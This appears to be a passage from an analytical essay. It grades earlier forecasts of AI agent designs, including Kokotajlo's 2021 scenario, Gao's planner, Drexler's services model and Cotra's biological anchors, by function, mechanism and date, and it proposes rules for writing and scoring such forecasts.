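More than half the predictions were right by either count of the grader's scores. Predictions for later years were less accurate, with the share that were fully right falling from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader reported a mean score of 1.43, with 8 predictions ambiguous and 6 wrong, but the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7, which gives a mean of 1.34. Several scores changed after the grader discussed them with the forecaster Eli Lifland, so the published figures may come from different versions of the list.

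One of Kokotajlo's best predictions was that AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. His worst included predictions that hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage. The grader had the impression, without doing a separate count, that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones and slightly underestimated the technology.

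Kokotajlo's own assessment is similar. He told Asterisk in 2026 that he had foreseen the steps from text predictors to chatbots, written reasoning and agents, along with their rough dates, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He counted his predictions about AI propaganda and political groups building separate internets as misses. He had also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. In his story, hundreds of millions of people talked regularly to chatbots in 2026, but by his account the actual number was already in the billions.

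The blogger Scott Alexander was even more favourable, writing in *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right" before listing some exceptions. American chip export controls and human-level Diplomacy both arrived in 2022, well before the story predicted, and the propaganda it predicted did not appear. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped Kokotajlo write and publicise the forecast that this essay introduces. He also dated the story two years before ChatGPT, although the gap was just under 16 months, which made the achievement look slightly greater.

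These grades are only indirect evidence about how well agent designs can be forecast. Many of the 35 predictions concern money, chips or public mood, and one is that hype would be building in 2022. Most of what Kokotajlo wrote about working agents is set in 2025 and 2026, after the graded period.

### Scoring the components

To grade a design, we have to judge what each part was for separately from how it was supposed to work. The table below grades the main parts of the blueprints this way, using the verdicts from the earlier sections. Only Kokotajlo gave dates.

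| Proposed part | Did agents need the function? | Was the mechanism right? | Was the date right? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over imagined futures (Gao) | Partly | No, except in formal proof | – | Bypassed; partly absorbed; kept in some provers |
| Memory as a summarised text (Gao) | Yes | Yes | – | Kept |
| Input and output modules (Gao) | Yes | Yes, except for screenshots | – | Kept; absorbed for screenshots |
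| Long-term store of tested knowledge (Wray and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | – | Kept; internal format bypassed |
| Written reasoning (Reynolds and McDonell; Kokotajlo) | Yes | Partly | A few months late | Absorbed |
| Reinforcement learning on the whole system (Kokotajlo) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Kept; games and joint training mostly bypassed |
| Bureaucracies (Kokotajlo) | Partly | Partly | Roughly | Kept in a smaller form; partly absorbed |
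| Online learning (Kokotajlo) | Unclear | None given | Right about the attempts | Not yet built |
| Small, separate questions (Ought) | Partly | Partly | – | Kept; imitating recorded human work bypassed; amplification not yet built |
| Separate specialised services (Drexler) | Yes | No | – | Mostly bypassed; coordination kept |
| Models of human approval (Drexler) | Yes | Yes | – | Kept |

Seven of the eleven functions are graded "yes", compared with three of the mechanisms. The "partly" grade covers a wide range of cases. For example, Reynolds and McDonell were right that a model should write out its reasoning, but reinforcement learning did far more than better prompts to improve that reasoning. A stricter grader could reasonably change several of these grades.

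The table also leaves out the parts that nobody proposed. An author who lists two safe parts can get a perfect score, while Kokotajlo, who covered almost everything, had more chances to be wrong. A fairer grade would include both *precision*, the share of the author's parts that turned out right, and *recall*, the share of a working agent's important parts that the author foresaw. All the blueprints would lose points on recall, because none of them gave a central role to rewarding a model for written reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

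### How loose matching earns credit

The entry for bureaucracies depends on what the word means. Kokotajlo now equates bureaucracies with agent frameworks, but three readings are possible:

- If a bureaucracy is any program that calls a model repeatedly, every agent is one and the forecast was right.
- If the calls must have different roles, the forecast fits Anthropic's research system and Claude Code's subagents, but not a simple loop such as mini-SWE-agent's.
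- If a bureaucracy is a system of many learned parts that train together, as in Kokotajlo's version of 2025, the forecast mostly failed.

Kokotajlo's forecast about bureaucracies is also least original on its loosest reading. Gao had already described one model doing several jobs through different prompts, and Ought had been splitting questions among workers since 2018. When Asterisk asked whether other people were working on bureaucracies at the time, Kokotajlo said he didn't remember.

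When a forecast is vague, one judge can count it as a hit and another as a miss. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, which left judges without a number for "substantially". The 2025 grader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions. Asterisk's interviewer listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

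A precise number doesn't help if the grader compares it with the wrong evidence. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the grader ranked this among his best predictions. As evidence, the grader's spreadsheet listed a model that had used 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a fourteenth as much. A commenter pointed this out and suggested Grok-2, which fits much better at 3 × 10²⁵. The high mark was probably fair, but the grader had apparently given it before finding evidence to support it.

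Readers disagreed about whether Drexler's forecast had come true. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credits him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a single entity. A commenter replied that the opposite had happened, because everybody who used GPT-4 was using copies of one model, with the same memories and much the same values. The commenter added that three big laboratories had three big models, not the economy of separate parts Drexler had described. The author answered that the copies did not coordinate or pursue a common goal, and that GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had said. Both descriptions were accurate, but the two readers disagreed over whether to count copies, models or agents, which the original prediction had not specified.

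### Functions are easier to foresee than mechanisms

The component table seems to support this explanation, but some of the difference follows from logic alone. A mechanism can't be more likely to appear than the function it performs. For example, an agent that repeatedly summarises its own history has a memory, but there are many other ways to give an agent memory. A forecaster with no special insight would therefore predict functions more accurately than mechanisms.

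To measure skill, a grader can compare the forecaster's probability *q* with the probability *p* that an informed outsider would have given at the time. One standard score is

log₂(*q*/*p*) if the event happens, and log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 95% chance that agents will need a memory, and the forecaster says 99%. The forecaster gains 0.06 points if agents do need one. Suppose the outsider also sees eight equally plausible kinds of memory, and the forecaster gives one of them a 60% chance and splits the rest evenly among the others. If the favored kind turns out to be the right one, the forecaster gains log₂(0.6/0.125), or 2.26 points, nearly forty times as much. If not, the forecaster loses 1.13 points. None of the blueprints included probabilities for their components, so nobody can calculate their real scores, but the example shows why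 Gao deserves more credit for describing compaction in 2020 than for noticing that GPT-3 needed a memory.

Most of the functions were easy to infer from GPT-3's shortcomings, but choosing a remedy was harder. Gao chose a search program because GPT-3 couldn't weigh a long plan in a single reply. Writing a much longer reply or trying an action to see what happened would also have solved the problem, and agents now do both.

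### Whether computation beat designed structure

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge of a problem. Many computer chess researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, but the program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and general methods also prevailed in computer vision. Sutton thought that building in human knowledge always helped in the short term but later held progress back. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives one reason from medicine, where designers had to leave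 out any expertise that doctors couldn't put into words.

Much of the record since 2019 fits this account. Strong models stopped needing SWE-agent's special commands, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without training on worked solutions, and general models took over most of the roles that Drexler had given to specialized ones.

What happened to Gao's planner fits *The Bitter Lesson* less well. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. The design in *Building AGI Using Language Models* relies on both and includes no hand-written rules about shops or paperclips. A reader who applied *The Bitter Lesson* to the blueprints in 2020 could easily have predicted that agents would work like Gao's planner, and would have been wrong about most of them.

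Search arguably moved elsewhere, since a reasoning model tries out approaches in writing and a coding agent tries them on real files. This partly supports the essay, but if every way of using more computation counts as search or learning, no outcome could have contradicted it.

A better test would follow one piece of designed structure, such as a planning procedure for a particular kind of task, across several generations of models. It would compare the agent's scores with and without the structure, using the same amount of computation. Sutton's argument implies that the benefit of the structure should shrink towards zero, or become negative, as models improve. A steady ten-point benefit over four or five generations would be evidence against his argument. The test must exclude models trained with the structure, because their weights have adapted to it, and structures such as recursive calls,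 which are a general way to use more computation.

Nobody has run this test over enough generations of models. SWE-agent's 7-point advantage over a plain shell with GPT-4 Turbo seems to have disappeared by 2025, which supports Sutton's view. The specialised procedure that Rodionov tested still helped GPT-5.6 Sol with unfamiliar games in 2026, and it could become a counterexample if later models also need it.

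Reinforcement learning also depends on human knowledge, because people wrote its questions, tests and training environments. This doesn't refute Sutton, who objected to building in how people think they think, because a test suite specifies only the result. But it helps explain why reasoning models improved most in subjects where a program can check the answers, which an argument about computing power alone wouldn't have predicted.

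The essay's biggest weakness as a guide to agent design is that it doesn't say when general methods will overtake hand-designed ones. That took two decades longer in Go than in chess. A scaffold that helps for three years and then becomes useless is consistent with the essay, but a forecast that agents would use it during those years would also have been right. *The Bitter Lesson* gives good reason to doubt that a designed part will last, but it is much less help in predicting what next year's agents will contain.

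### Asking for the obvious next step

Kokotajlo gave Asterisk a simpler explanation of his success. He said he had looked at the technology available in 2021, asked what the obvious next step was, and then asked the same question about that step. This took him from text predictors to chatbots, and then to notes-to-self and bureaucracies.

The method keeps forecasts close to what engineers can build, and it produced the right order for these steps. But it quickly becomes unreliable as steps are added. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being correct, a chain of four has only a 41% chance of being entirely correct, so Kokotajlo was right to credit luck as well.

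The same reasoning led him to video games, which also looked like an obvious step until he considered the cost. His method is good at producing candidates, but it needs a separate way to rule out the ones nobody would pay for.

*My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) reviews its author's badly wrong 2020 forecast, also based on GPT-3, that AGI would arrive within one to three years. GPT-3 had seemed close to human performance in language, and the author thought that surpassing people at predicting the next word might be enough for general intelligence, because that task covers so many others, including academic research. The author also expected major improvements in architecture. Researchers tried many alternatives, but by August 2023 none had beaten small modifications of GPT-2's design in models with billions of weights.

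The author still thought that next-word prediction was enough and that only the timing had been wrong. The author multiplied the original estimate by six, following a joke rule for software engineers, and got a new window of 2026 to 2038. The review was unusually candid, and in it the author also admitted that robotics had turned out to be much harder than expected. But a claim is very hard to prove wrong if its timeline can be extended sixfold. In 2020, a better architecture probably looked as obvious a next step as written reasoning did.

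### Forgotten forecasts

Few people publish reviews of failed designs, so failures like this one are hard to find. MIRI's plan to collect human-written thoughts is another such failure, remembered mainly for its large prizes. The blueprints in this comparison are mostly ones that people still discuss, partly because agents came to resemble them.

Kokotajlo's story came out of a workshop that he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group's *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) aimed to collect concrete stories about AI that covered the range of plausible scenarios. Its *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) lists the resulting stories, usually drafts, alongside films and novels. Kokotajlo's story has 596 points from readers, the most of any post that links to the event page, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*. The next has 155, and several others have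 fewer than 50. Not all of these posts are forecasts. Readers can also add points years later, so the gap partly reflects how accurate the story proved to be.

If enough people predict different futures, one of them will look prescient. Suppose 20 people each write a story with 35 checkable claims, and each claim independently has a 50% chance of coming true. The average story will get 17.5 right, but the best will get about 23, which is more than Kokotajlo's 19. If each claim has only a 30% chance, the best story will get about 16. Picking out the best story afterwards could therefore explain his score if his claims were fairly easy, but probably not if they were hard. Claims in a real story also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a very high score more likely.

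The case for Kokotajlo's skill depends on how difficult his predictions were, and the evidence for their difficulty is weak. One person rated it in 2025, already knowing what had happened. In hindsight, it's easy to forget how strange an idea once seemed, or that specialists already took it for granted.

Some evidence suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. According to Alexander, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the story appeared, when most of its dates were still in the future. At least some well-informed people apparently valued his judgement before they could check most of his forecasts.

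The cases are also few and not independent. A table of hits and misses treats Gao's thought experiment and Drexler's advice as if they were forecasts. The record can show which kinds of mistakes occurred, but not a reliable success rate for forecasting designs.

### Forecasting quantities instead

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors tried to date AGI without describing its design. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons such as the human brain and the whole of animal evolution, and then estimated when somebody would have that much. In simplified form, if the systems of 2020 fall short by a factor *R*, and effective computation grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

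*t* = log *R* / log *g*.

Effective computation is the physical computation used in training multiplied by a *compute efficiency gain*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this gain as the factor by which better software reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander found that Cotra's report had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computing would fall. But she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 14, while 200% multiplies it by about 59,000.

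By Alexander's totals, effective computation was forecast to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and actually grew by a factor of 10.7. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the formula gives a wait of about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual rate. This ten-year reduction is close to the change John Crox found when he put recent data into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth factor for physical computation alone, so one of the two figures may be a mistake, but the forecast's error about algorithms doesn't depend on that.

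The mistake came mainly from relying on one study, which found that the computation needed to match an early image classifier halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for AGI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching that classifier was easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

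The correct value is still in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain each year, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including improvements made after the initial training. Numerical forecasts can therefore suffer from loose definitions too, though the disagreement is easier to see when everyone has to write down a number.

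Cotra accurately forecast spending and hardware prices, which had long records to extrapolate. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was wrong because it depended on what new designs researchers would invent.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method itself was unsound. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because some errors cancel, and five such guesses typically give a combined error of less than fivefold. But if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all, averaging several guesses about it only hides the problem. The article also points out that Cotra's model had no place for the extra computation that reasoning models use after training. Alexander considers this change too small to explain her error, and one commenter on the reply agrees, because long reasoning soon becomes expensive.

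For anyone interested in design, the omission matters more than its effect on the date. Cotra's model could have been right about every quantity without predicting reasoning models at all, whereas Kokotajlo described a version of them. He also used her kind of forecast for his quantities, and told Asterisk that he got the model sizes in his story by extrapolating the trends in work such as hers. He arrived at the components by reasoning about the next step.

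People can forecast measured AI abilities quite well over short periods. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents with experience in AI had five years or less.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
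| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, use of a computer screen | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

As in Kokotajlo's story, the technical forecasts were mostly better than the social and economic ones. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. None of these questions were about how the systems would work. Someone could predict the FrontierMath score almost exactly without knowing whether it would come from tree search, longer reasoning or better tools.

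### Writing and grading a design forecast

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems with a few habits:

1. **Give the function, the mechanism and the date separate probabilities.** Gao might have written that there was a 70% chance that agents would compare several options before an irreversible action, and a 15% chance that the leading coding agent of 2025 would use a separate search program to do it. He could then have been right about the first and lost little on the second.
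2. **Name the main rivals to the mechanism.** For Gao's planner, these were longer written reasoning and real trial and error. Listing them would have made it harder to treat search as the only remedy.
3. **Use a window instead of a single year.** The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives some of his predictions a "no earlier than" date and a "by" date, and scores them publicly every year. This exposes a forecast that was too pessimistic as well as one that was too optimistic.
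4. **Estimate who would pay for each step.** A rough calculation of the cost of processing video would have cast doubt on games as a training ground in 2021.
5. **Spend the most time on the least certain part.** Cotra did the reverse with algorithmic progress. Trying a range of values for it would have shown how much the date depended on that number.
6. **Leave out a number that would mislead.** A commenter on the reply to Alexander had once had to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years ahead, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter's report explained this and gave readers a flowchart of possible developments, with a response to each.

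The author should also say whether the text is a forecast, a recommendation or a demonstration that something is possible, so that readers judge it accordingly.

Graders also need rules, preferably set before they know the outcome. They should start by settling on a list of claims, because different readers find different ones. The 2025 grader recorded 33 predictions, and a language model then found two more. Graders should also write down what would count as a failure for each claim. For "bureaucracy", this means choosing one of the three readings and keeping to it.

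At least two people should then score the claims independently and publish how often they disagreed. In early 2025, the model that found the missing predictions was a poor substitute for a second human scorer. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a 0-to-2 scale, though it had no web access. Stronger models with search tools could probably do better now, but a model that has read about the outcome would also be scoring with hindsight.

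The most useful comparison would be with other forecasts from the same date. For Kokotajlo's story, that means grading every scenario from the 2021 workshop, including the forgotten ones, against the same list of events.
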